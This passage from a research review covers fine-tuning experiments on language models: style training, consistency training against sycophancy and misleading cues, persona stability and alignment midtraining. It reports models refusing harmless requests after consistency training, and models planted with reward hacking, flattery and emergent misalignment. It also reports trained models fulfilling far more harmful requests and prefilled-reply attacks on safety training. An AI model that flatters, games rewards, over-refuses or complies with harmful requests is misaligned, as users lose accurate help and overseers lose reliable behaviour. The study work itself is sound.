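To separate the effect of the text from the effect of fine-tuning, Han trained four arms on the same prompts with the same recipe, changing only the target text, meaning the responses that the model learns to reproduce:

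- Style: short rewritten responses.
- Neutral: the original long responses.
- Length-matched: the original responses, cut at the end of a sentence to the length of the rewritten ones.
- Hedge-preserving: short responses that keep hedges and clarifying questions.

The table shows how much the answer rate on ambiguous questions changed, in percentage points.

| Arm | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
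|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Neutral | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Length-matched | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Hedge-preserving | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | −0.48 |

The gap between the style and neutral arms is 2.34 points, almost three times the style arm's gain over the untrained model. Fine-tuning on the original responses made the model more cautious, so comparing the style arm only with the untrained model would understate the effect of the rewritten text. Every style run answered more often than every neutral run. Resampling the question templates gives a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.6 points for the gap, but this does not account for variation between training runs, of which there were only three per arm. Only one of the three style runs differed significantly from the untrained model.

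The experiment does not show which feature of the rewritten text mattered. If length alone were responsible, the length-matched arm should have behaved like the style arm, but its mean was between those of the style and neutral arms. Shortening the responses also reduced the share with hedges from 51.5% to 23.5% and the share with clarifying questions from 33.7% to 8.7%. The trained model still wrote long responses of about 1,300 characters.

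Han added the hedge-preserving arm to separate the effect of brevity from that of hedging, but its three runs differed by 4.23 points, too much to support either explanation. The experiment does show that the form of the target text affected how often the model answered without evidence.

### How often a model answers and what it answers

Han also asked whether the style-trained model gave more stereotyped answers because it answered more questions or because its answers had become more stereotyped. Suppose a model receives N ambiguous questions, answers n of them and gives a stereotyped answer to s. Then

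s/N = (n/N) × (s/n), or S = A × L.

S is the overall rate of stereotyped answers, A is the answer rate and L is the stereotyped share among the answers. With 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it, the change is

S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>0</sub> = A<sub>1</sub>L<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>L<sub>0</sub>.

Subtracting and adding A<sub>1</sub>L<sub>0</sub> splits this into two parts:

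S<sub>1</sub> − S<sub>0</sub> = L<sub>0</sub>(A<sub>1</sub> − A<sub>0</sub>) + A<sub>1</sub>(L<sub>1</sub> − L<sub>0</sub>).

The first part comes from the model answering more or fewer questions, and the second from a change in the share of its answers that are stereotyped. The next table applies this split to an invented model that receives 1,000 ambiguous questions before and after safety training.

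| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 160 | 90 |
| Other answers naming someone | 40 | 10 |
| Answer rate (A) | 20% | 10% |
| Stereotyped share of answers (L) | 80% | 90% |
| Overall stereotyped rate (S) | 16% | 9% |

The first part is 0.80 × (−10) = −8 points and the second is 0.10 × 10 = +1 point, for a total of −7 points. Users see far fewer stereotyped answers, but anyone who compared only the shares would conclude that the model became more biased.

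The share can rise even if the model never changes an answer from one person to the other. In the example, the model may simply have stopped answering 70 questions that it used to give a stereotyped answer and 30 that it used to give another answer. The two shares then describe different sets of questions, and the training determined which questions the second set contains.

This happened when Han gave the style-trained model additional safety training. The stereotyped share rose from 86.2% to 93.0%, while the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535. The model had already given 517 of those 535 answers before the safety training. According to Han's counts, the stereotyped share hardly changed on the 564 questions that the model answered both times, going from 93.4% to 92.9%. This comparison does not show which person the model would have named on the questions it declined to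 answer after the safety training.

In the first style run, the overall stereotyped rate rose by 1.24 points, of which 1.15 came from answering more questions and 0.09 from a higher stereotyped share. Across 17 comparisons between trained models and the starting model, the contribution from the share never exceeded 0.45 points. Han points out that the formula used to split the change is always true, so the finding is only that most of the change came from the answer rate. The contribution from the share can also be small when the share itself changes a lot, because the formula multiplies that change by the answer rate. At an answer rate of 20%, a 5-point change in the share adds only 1 point to the overall rate.

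The answer rate depends on how the test arranges the options. Before testing, Han required the safety-trained model to decline at least 93% of ambiguous questions. Across ten arrangements of the options, the model declined between 92.60% and 93.16% of them, so it passed in two arrangements and failed in eight. In a separate test, moving the options changed whether the model answered at all on 7.8% of questions.

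### Giving both models the same length

The second behaviour was giving investors warnings, such as that they could lose their capital. Han used 48 prompts and two detectors that search for set patterns of words. The strict detector requires wording close to that of Korean industry rules, and the loose one accepts more variants. After style training, the rate of required warnings fell by about 22 percentage points under both detectors.

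The responses had also become much shorter. Han tried a common adjustment for this, including length as a variable in a regression, and the estimated effect of style training changed sign. Han rejected this result because the training itself had changed the length. The adjustment compares responses of similar length, so it sets the trained model's unusually long responses against the starting model's unusually short ones, and these may answer different kinds of questions. Ibrahim and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment, and the estimated harm of warmth training fell only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Because the adjustment has this flaw, their result is weak evidence that length played no part.

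Han instead told both models how long to make their responses, using an enlarged set of 192 prompts. The table shows the style-trained model's warning rate minus the starting model's, in percentage points.

| Requested length | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 200 characters | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| 400 characters | −5.1 | −3.3 |
| 800 characters | −5.3 | −4.4 |

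At 400 characters or more, the gap was only 3 to 5 points, though still statistically significant, and at 200 or fewer there was no detectable difference. Asking the starting model for short responses is therefore enough to reproduce most of the loss. Style training could still have reduced the warnings in some way other than by shortening the responses.

The responses had room for the missing warnings. Han trained another version of the model specifically to include them, and at 100 characters it did so about 60 points more often than the starting model. At 800 characters the gap was 72 to 82 points, although the trained model's responses were little more than half as long. Unlike the effect of style training, this gain remained large when both models had the same length instruction, which is strong evidence that the training changed what content the model includes.

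Han acknowledges a serious weakness in all the disclosure results. The test program recorded the name of the model it was meant to query but didn't check which model the server was running, so Han can't confirm which model wrote which responses. If the starting model had accidentally answered in both arms of the length test, the gap would also have shrunk to almost nothing. The 3 to 5 points that remained under both detectors make a complete mix-up less likely, but only a repeat with verified models could rule it out. The KoBBQ results don't have this problem, because Han checked the model's identity before those runs.

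The two detectors also agreed much less on some models than on others. The strict detector confirmed 67% of the warnings found by the loose one for the starting model, 44% for the style-trained model and 99% for the model trained to include warnings. After style training, the warning rate fell by about 22 percentage points on both detectors, but this was a relative fall of 78% on the strict detector and 61% on the loose one. Han did not check either detector against human readers, so the true loss is unknown.

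## Training for consistency, and the risk of ignoring what matters

Consistency training directly teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the clean one. The training target is the model's own response to the clean prompt, so the developer doesn't need to supply correct answers. This can make the model harder to mislead, but the model can also meet the training objective by ignoring the added text, even when that text is useful.

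### Repeating the clean answer

Suppose the clean prompt is "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Sydney (B) Canberra". The output-based version of the method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. The developer gives the starting model the clean prompt and saves its response, "B".
2. The developer puts an irrelevant cue in front of the question, here a user's remark: "I'm fairly sure it's A."
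3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the saved response after the altered prompt.

If y<sub>t</sub> is the t-th token of the saved response, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy:

L<sub>BCT</sub> = −Σ<sub>t</sub> ln P(y<sub>t</sub> given the altered prompt and the earlier tokens of y).

If the remark cuts the probability of "B" from 90% to 40%, the loss for that token is 0.92. The loss falls to 0.11 once the probability is back at 90%.

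Irpan and colleagues took BCT from earlier work and added a version that acts inside the model, activation consistency training (ACT). A model processes a prompt in layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, the activations, for every token. ACT makes the activations for the altered prompt resemble those for the clean one:

L<sub>ACT</sub> = average over l and t of ‖h<sub>l,t</sub>(altered prompt) − h<sup>0</sup><sub>l,t</sub>(clean prompt)‖².

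Here h<sub>l,t</sub> is the list after layer l at token t, and h<sup>0</sup> is the corresponding list from the starting model, which stays fixed. The squared double bars mean that the differences between the two lists are squared and added up. ACT never uses a response. It also covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. In the example, those tokens are the whole question. If the remark came last, the prompts would share little more than a closing marker at the end.

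The researchers first checked whether matching activations would help. When they replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, with those from the clean prompt, the share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. That is about the highest share possible. The model answered 61% of the unmodified four-option questions correctly, so if its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13% of the time even if the user suggested nothing.

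### Flattery before and after training

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, and tested them on MMLU. They compared BCT and ACT with two baselines:

- Preference training, or DPO, teaches the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the altered one.
- Fine-tuning on older responses works like BCT, but the targets came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model.

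Each cell below shows the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Untrained | Older responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
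| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

BCT raised the first figure by 10 to 13 points on the Gemma models but by only 3 on Gemini, and changed accuracy by less than 2 points. ACT did about as well on the Gemma models and hardly helped Gemini. DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini 13 points worse. Training on the older responses lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is a strong argument for fresh targets.

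These gains fall short of full consistency. Under the even-spread assumption, the ceiling for Gemini is about 97%, so BCT closed only about 30% of the gap. On the Gemma models it closed 34% to 45%. The 95% intervals, roughly one point either way, account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. The comparison also didn't include a model trained on the same saved answers without the user's remark, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from practice with multiple-choice questions.

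### Newer methods and other failures

BCT trains on saved text, which the model might simply memorise. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model write its own response to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the starting model, which sees the clean prompt, then grades that response token by token:

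δ<sub>t</sub> = ln P<sub>model</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> given the altered prompt) − ln P<sub>copy</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> given the clean prompt),

where both probabilities also take the earlier tokens into account. If the model gives "A" a probability of 60% after the remark and the copy gives it 10% without the remark, δ is ln 6 = 1.79, and training makes "A" less likely. Averaged over three models, this method reduced the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. It also did less damage. On three benchmarks of general ability, BCT against flattery cost gpt-oss-20b between 15 and 35 points, and the new method about 7 at most.

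In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two internal targets. AttCT matches the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier token, and MLPCT matches activations inside the blocks that process each token after attention. The researchers also applied consistency training to four further problems. One was misbehaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the training data, and BCT nearly eliminated it.

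They then tested whether training against one failure helped with others. The table shows three trained versions of Gemma-3-27B-IT. Lower is better throughout.

| Trained against | Flattery, relative to untrained | Harmful requests fulfilled | Frustrated language, 0 to 10 | Extra compliance when an attacker writes the reply's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
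| Flattery (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Attacks on safety training (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

A model judge scored "frustrated language", meaning distress-like wording after a user repeatedly rejects the tested model's answers. Training against frustration almost eliminated this language, but the trained model fulfilled 87% of harmful requests instead of 49%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. Training against flattery increased the frustration score.

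The third row is odd because training against attacks reduced flattery by more than half but did not reduce the success of attacks. A developer who tested this model only for flattery would have credited the method with an unintended benefit and missed that it failed at its purpose. Each row describes a single trained model, so two-point differences, such as those between 47%, 49% and 51%, could easily be chance.

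### Perturbations absent from training

Most developers hold out questions so that they can test the model on new ones. That isn't enough to support a claim of robustness, because the model may still have seen the same kinds of perturbations in training.

| What the test holds out | What the model may have learned instead of robustness |
|---|---|
| Questions | To ignore one particular remark or to read one kind of typing error |
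| Wordings | The habits of the person or model that wrote the paraphrases |
| Paraphrase writers | To handle paraphrases, but not typing errors or a new order |
| Whole families of perturbation | Much less, though tasks and languages may still be familiar |

A family is a kind of change, such as typing errors, paraphrases or added remarks. PPCL lost its advantage on held-out tasks, which is a reason to hold out tasks as well as families.

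Where a cue appears can matter more than how it is worded. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT. RMCT is a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model for giving the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it. In training, the suggested answer always came before the question. All four methods made the models less likely to follow it, and new wordings in front of the answer options lost about as much influence as familiar ones. Testing only new wordings would therefore have made the training look successful.

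When the researchers moved the cue to after the options, most of the benefit disappeared. For cues that the original Llama model followed at similar rates in both positions, ACT removed 82% of the harmful following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harmful following on both models, and BCT made Llama worse than before training. The benefit also carried over only weakly to five other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer or misleading examples.

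RMCT appeared to depend less on the cue's position. This held up on Llama, but the Gemma version had become biased towards one letter, answering "D" to 54% of questions without any cue. A model with this bias seems to resist any cue that names another letter. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted every wrong answer as following the cue and excluded questions whose correct answer was the letter the model was biased towards. By this stricter count, the Gemma version removed only 18% of harmful following when the cue came just after the options, compared with 36% for BCT.

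Robustness to one family of manipulation can even come with weakness to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that output a score instead of text, such as rerankers, which score how relevant a passage is to a search query. They trained each model against one family and tested it against several. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the rerankers.

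| Trained on | Random edits to letters and words | Edits chosen using the model's gradients | Inserted unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulations | 94.2% | 97.9% | 21.1% |
| Random edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 23.0% |
| Edits chosen using gradients | 85.2% | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% | 98.3% | 21.1% |

An edit attack succeeded if it pushed an irrelevant passage to the top of the ranking, and an insertion attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score. Each training method worked best against the type of attack it trained on. Training on inserted text almost eliminated the model's vulnerability to insertions but left it slightly more vulnerable to edits.

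Paraphrase training helped little. Attackers needed an average of 114 random edits after it, compared with 122 for the untreated reranker and 270 after training on random edits. It did slightly better with reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, raising the average from 98 to 128 edits. Tamber and colleagues therefore left paraphrases out of their combined method. But none of their attacks was a paraphrase, so the study shows only that paraphrase training gives little protection against the manipulations they tested. It may still make scores more stable under paraphrase.

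A more encouraging result comes from *Hallucination-R1*, a model trained to write paraphrases that preserve the meaning but cause errors. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Hallucination-R1's paraphrases of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, then tested it on up to eight paraphrases per question from each of four writers. The training used no questions from PopQA, a second set of factual questions. The figures are the percentage of questions for which the model answered every valid paraphrase correctly.

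| Paraphrase writer | SimpleQuestions, before | After | PopQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 18.7% | 7.9% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% | 19.1% | 9.2% | 12.9% |

On SimpleQuestions, the gains with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B as writers are at least as large as those with the writer used in training, so familiarity with one writer's style can't explain them. The share of questions with at least one correct answer fell with every writer, which suggests that the model became more consistent and did not simply learn more facts.

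The study compares the fine-tuned model only with the untuned one, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions might explain much of the gain. All four writers were language models, so the result may not extend to the way people reword questions.

### Pairs that should and should not change the answer

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, writes the goal as

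f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x,

where x is a prompt, g a change that should not matter and f(x) the model's response. A model that gives every prompt the same response satisfies this equation perfectly. Tests therefore also have to measure retained sensitivity, meaning that the answer still changes when the prompt changes in a way that matters.

The simplest design gives each clean prompt two companions:

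| Version | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A recipe for four people needs 300 g of rice. How much do six people need? | 450 g |
| Harmless change | How much rice do six people need if a recipe for four uses 300 g? | 450 g |
| Meaningful change | A recipe for four people needs 300 g of rice. How much do eight people need? | 600 g |

A model that answers 450 g all three times is stable for the wrong reason, because it ignores the meaningful change as well as the harmless one. The two changes should alter about the same amount of text in most pairs. Otherwise, a model could do well by reacting only to large edits.

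The idea predates today's chatbots. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for testing language software. It separates invariance tests, where the output should stay the same, from directional tests, where the output should move in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a customer's review should not make a program rate the review as more positive. The same year, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to a test question, usually ones that change the right answer. A model gets credit only if it answers the whole set correctly. ProtectionBench's reversed scenes, where the danger moves from the cup to the cat, apply the same principle to choices.

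Scoring whole pairs matters, because separate averages can hide the result. The next table uses invented figures.

| | Right after the harmless change | Right after the meaningful change | Right after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 85% | between 65% and 80% |
| Trained model | 90% | 70% | between 60% and 70% |

A test of only harmless rewordings would show a gain of 10 points, but the trained model has also lost 15 points of sensitivity. The averages alone do not show which model handles more pairs correctly. In the last column, the lower limit is the sum of the two averages minus 100, and the upper limit is the smaller average.

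A natural test for flattery compares how a model responds when a user suggests a wrong answer and when a user suggests the right one. Gupta and colleagues gave both kinds of suggestion on questions that the models answered wrongly without help. The models adopted each kind more than half the time before training, and far less often afterwards. Across the four methods, right suggestions lost between 2 points less and 7 points more influence than wrong ones, so the models had learned to give suggestions less weight without learning to judge whether they were right.

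The training objective explains this result, because a model minimises every one of these losses by ignoring the remark. In training, 80% of the remarks named a wrong answer. Even when the remark was right, the BCT target was the model's own earlier answer. For Gemma, that answer disagreed with the remark on 144 of 239 questions. Gupta and colleagues also tried choosing BCT's targets according to whether the remark was correct, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

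Whether this loss matters depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own, a wrong suggestion overturns 30% of its right answers and a right suggestion corrects 60% of its wrong ones. If a share u of suggestions is right, listening to users gains 20 × 0.6 × u answers and loses 80 × 0.3 × (1 − u). The two are equal when

12u = 24(1 − u), or u = 2/3.

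Below that threshold, a model that ignores every suggestion gives more correct answers, but above it, the training makes the model less accurate. The calculation assumes users are equally reliable whether a question is easy or hard for the model.

A guess offered without evidence looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so it may be unreasonable to expect a model to tell the difference. A fairer test compares how the model responds to unsupported pressure and to real evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) ran this test in two-turn conversations where the user's feedback either contained real evidence or did not. Methods that made models yield less to pressure often also reduced justified changes of mind, even when the training aimed both to resist pressure and to preserve those changes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models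 that yielded more to pressure also tended to update more on evidence.

Tests of refusals should likewise pair harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them. In experiments by Irpan and colleagues, BCT reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set, but the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that there would be fewer of these mistaken refusals if harmless examples were mixed into training, a standard practice they left out. They also warn that consistency training might teach models to ignore too much, and say their tests for this were not exhaustive.

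### Stable across personas, or out of character

Some prompts contain text that should matter for one purpose and not for another. If a user tells a model to act as a kindergarten pupil, its tone should change, but its ability to solve a mathematics problem perhaps should not. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its persona stability score is the accuracy under the worst persona divided by the accuracy under the best, so 1 means the persona makes no difference to accuracy.

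They started every arm from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, trained it on the same school-level word problems with a matched budget, and tested it with personas that were not used in training. The table shows results on MATH-500 and a role-playing score, which measures how well the model keeps its assigned identity.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability score | Role-playing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
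| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning with personas, ordinary solutions | 33.0% | 35.3% | 0.880 | 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning with personas, solutions in character | 24.8% | 41.2% | 0.591 | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning without personas | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with personas (PerMix-RLVR) | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

The second row has the highest stability score, largely because accuracy fell under the best persona. The model also became worse at staying in character. Teaching the model to write in character improved its role-playing but reduced stability. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, improved stability a little but made role-playing slightly worse. Adding a random persona to each training prompt improved both.

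The paper's theoretical argument for this success proves less than it seems to. It shows that an idealised form of the training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every persona. If accuracy is 60% under one persona and 80% under another, tripling the odds gives 82% and 92%, and the stability score rises from 0.75 to 0.89. But the gap in log-odds stays the same, so by that measure the model is no less sensitive to personas, even though it is more accurate.

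The measured results are better than the argument predicts. In log-odds, the gap between the best and worst persona was 0.75 before training, 0.65 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.31 after PerMix-RLVR, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the improvement. The differences in role-playing are harder to judge, because Oh and colleagues averaged five repeated evaluations for each persona rather than five separate training runs.

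### When the clean answer is the problem

A perfectly consistent model is only as good as its responses to clean prompts. If a model flatters users or cheats on tasks when the prompt contains no cue to do so, consistency training gives it more examples of that behavior.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 versions of seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They had deliberately given each version one of four faults. Besides BCT and ACT, they tried five methods that fine-tune a model on its own selected or revised answers, such as the answer it is most confident in or answers that agree across different formats. The table shows how BCT and ACT changed the rate of each fault, and in how many of 20 runs the fault became less common.

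| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 points (20) | −48.5 points (19) |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) | −17.2 points (19) | −17.5 points (19) |
| Reliance on misleading features in restaurant reviews | +9.5 points (6) | −13.2 points (14) |
| Flattery | +18.8 points (2) | +10.0 points (7) |

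The methods that Irpan and colleagues had used to reduce flattery increased it here, although the result for BCT could be due to chance. Africa and Mani suggest that the starting models explain the difference. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models whose clean answers were mostly free of flattery, while the models used here already produced it systematically, so the training targets often contained flattery. Across all seven methods, only 25% of the flattery runs showed an improvement.

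They explain the difference between faults by saying that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same across responses and weakens behaviour that varies. Flattering responses followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. When an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model answered the same prompts, their responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for flattery. This fits the explanation, but with so few kinds of fault, some other difference between them could also be responsible.

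Some of the reduction in reward hacking from the five answer-based methods may come simply from training models on their own answers. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned some of the models on a single ordinary answer the model had written to each prompt, with no selection, revision or check for agreement. Reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average. The control reduced flattery by 0.7 points, while fine-tuning on revised answers raised it by 7.8, so the increase in flattery does seem to depend on what the five methods add.

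The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training increased flattery by an average of 19.8 points in flattering models built from base versions of Llama 3.1, but changed it by only −0.2 points in those built from the instruction-tuned versions. A developer who starts from a finished chat model may therefore never see the problem, while one who applies the same method earlier in training could make flattery much worse.

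Consistency training also made the models comply more with harmful requests, a side effect outside the four faults. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

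## Values, motives and character under changed wording

A claim that a model has a disposition implies more than stable answers. If a developer says that training has made a model care about fairness, the model should choose the fair option even when another is cheaper. It should do this when it acts, not only when someone asks about its principles. It should also do this both on prompts that closely resemble the training data and on prompts that look nothing like it.

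Choices where motives conflict are essential because different motives often recommend the same thing. A shopkeeper who gives correct change may be honest or may only fear losing customers, and watching a thousand sales won't reveal which. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If A and B are the two possible motives, then after n choices

odds of A over B = odds beforehand × R<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>2</sub> × … × R<sub>n</sub>,

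where R<sub>i</sub> is the probability of choice i under motive A divided by its probability under motive B. When both motives lead to the same choice, R is 1 and the odds stay where they were. A hundred paraphrases of such a question only multiply the odds by 1 a hundred times. A single question on which A leads to the observed choice 90% of the time, and B 10% of the time, multiplies them by 9.

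### Choosing crews by rule or by price

Baines and colleagues designed their tests around choices that distinguish between two motives. They studied alignment midtraining, in which a developer trains a base model on documents about the desired rules or motives before teaching it to follow instructions. The developer hopes these documents will shape what the model learns from later examples, which can never cover every situation.

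In the main task, Dispatch, the model plays a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A clerk with the Coin motive chooses the crew with the lowest total price. A clerk with the Charter motive follows a rulebook that never mentions price. Under the Charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has completed fewer than three runs that week and has any speciality the voyage requires. The voyage then goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules break ties. The table gives a simplified, invented case for a voyage of difficulty 4.

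| Crew | Skill | Runs this year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 5 | 3 | 750 coins |
| Birch | 5 | 7 | 600 coins |
| Cole | 3 | 1 | 500 coins |

A Coin clerk picks Cole, the cheapest. A Charter clerk picks Ash, because Cole lacks the skill and Birch has had more runs than Ash. If Ash charged 450 coins, both clerks would pick Ash. The researchers could therefore control whether a case separated the motives by changing only the prices.

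The researchers trained copies of the same base model on three kinds of documents: descriptions of AI clerks who follow the Charter, descriptions of AI clerks who maximise profit, and, as a control, the same amount of unrelated text. Every copy then received the same instruction training and 8,192 examples of the task. In the basic version, the Charter and Coin choices agreed in all these examples, so the examples taught the task without revealing a motive. In the test cases, the two choices differed.

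The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights and was trained on 190 million tokens of documents. It chose the Charter's crew in 90% of the test cases after the Charter documents, 37% after the control text and 5% after the Coin documents. The Charter documents therefore account for 53 of the 90 percentage points.

This result also held under new wording. The researchers presented the cases through 100 templates, including memos, letters, tables and telegrams. They trained on 90 and tested on the other ten.

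### What 164 examples changed

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases where the motives disagreed and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The table shows how often the trained models chose the Charter's crew. The two larger models received 190 million tokens of documents and the smallest received 50 million.

| Model | Charter documents, no conflicting examples | Control, no conflicting examples | Charter documents, 2% favouring Coin | Control, 2% favouring Coin |
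|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75% | 43% | 5% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 22% | 9% | 8% |

In GLM-4.5-Air, the advantage of the Charter documents shrank from 53 points to 8. Using about five times as many documents raised the final figure only from 13% to 17%.

Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples could outweigh so many documents. The 164 replacements are only 2% of the examples, but they contain all of the examples' evidence about motive, because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well (a likelihood ratio of 1). Models do not literally learn by Bayes' rule, but the control models behaved much as it would predict. When the 164 examples favoured the Charter instead, the GLM control chose the Charter's crew in 77% of cases, up from 37%, which was most of the effect that 190 million tokens of documents had.

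Examples did not always override the documents this easily. GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew in 92% of cases after the Coin documents. After 164 examples favouring the Charter, it still chose the cheapest crew in 46% of cases and the Charter's crew in 38%. Its preference weakened but did not reverse, although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversing in both directions. The control model chose the cheapest crew in only 9% of cases after the same examples.

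Most of these figures come from a single training run. A fall from 90% to 13% is far larger than the usual difference between seeds, and similar falls occurred in all three models. The gap between 5% and 10% for Gemma 3 27B could easily be due to chance.

### Disturbing the training or the prompt

A paraphrase test rewords the prompts given to a finished model and shows whether users will see the same behaviour however they phrase a request. Replacing training examples produces a different model and shows whether the method will still work when the rest of the training is imperfect, which matters to a developer who wants to use it elsewhere.

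A model can pass a paraphrase test even when its training is easy to undo. The Charter-trained GLM kept its motive under ten unfamiliar templates, yet 164 examples could undo the training. Charter-trained versions of Gemma 3 27B followed the Charter noticeably more often only when the prompt contained the full rules. Reminding them that they were AI dispatchers, or telling them to follow the Charter by name, made no noticeable difference.

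Disturbing the training takes much more compute than disturbing the prompts, because each change requires a new training run in every arm. The conflicting examples in Dispatch came from the same task as the test, which makes the test severe. Conflicting examples from an unrelated task might have done much less damage. But real training data does contain mistakes and contradictions, and Baines and colleagues expect such conflicts in the training of commercial models.

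### Statements that outlast the behaviour

The conflicting examples changed the model's choices but not what it wrote about the Charter. The researchers compared the two Charter-trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one trained with the conflicting examples and one without. They gave both a multiple-choice quiz on the rules, with 14 differently worded questions for each. They also asked the models how they would choose a crew, how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, and whether a company should honour its fairness policy when another supplier was cheaper.

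The two models gave very similar results on all these measures. Both recited the rules correctly and favored following rules over making a profit. But one chose the Charter's crew in 90% of the Dispatch cases and the other in 13%. A developer who tested the disposition only through conversation would have missed this difference, however many wordings they tried.

The researchers also measured how much the models would pay to follow the Charter. In the main test, the Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average. They then set this ratio to different values. Without the conflicting examples, Charter-trained models kept choosing the Charter's crew as its price rose, but with them, the share of choices that went to that crew fell sharply. This kind of test gives more information than a single percentage because two models can make the same choice when the price difference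 is small and different choices when it is large.

### Rules that later training did not demonstrate

Developers also hope that a written set of principles will guide a model in situations that no training example covers. Baines and colleagues tested this with seven of the Charter's rules. The documents discussed all seven, but only five decided choices in the later examples, all of which favoured the Charter for this test. The other two rules limited runs per week and gave priority to crews with more deferrals that quarter.

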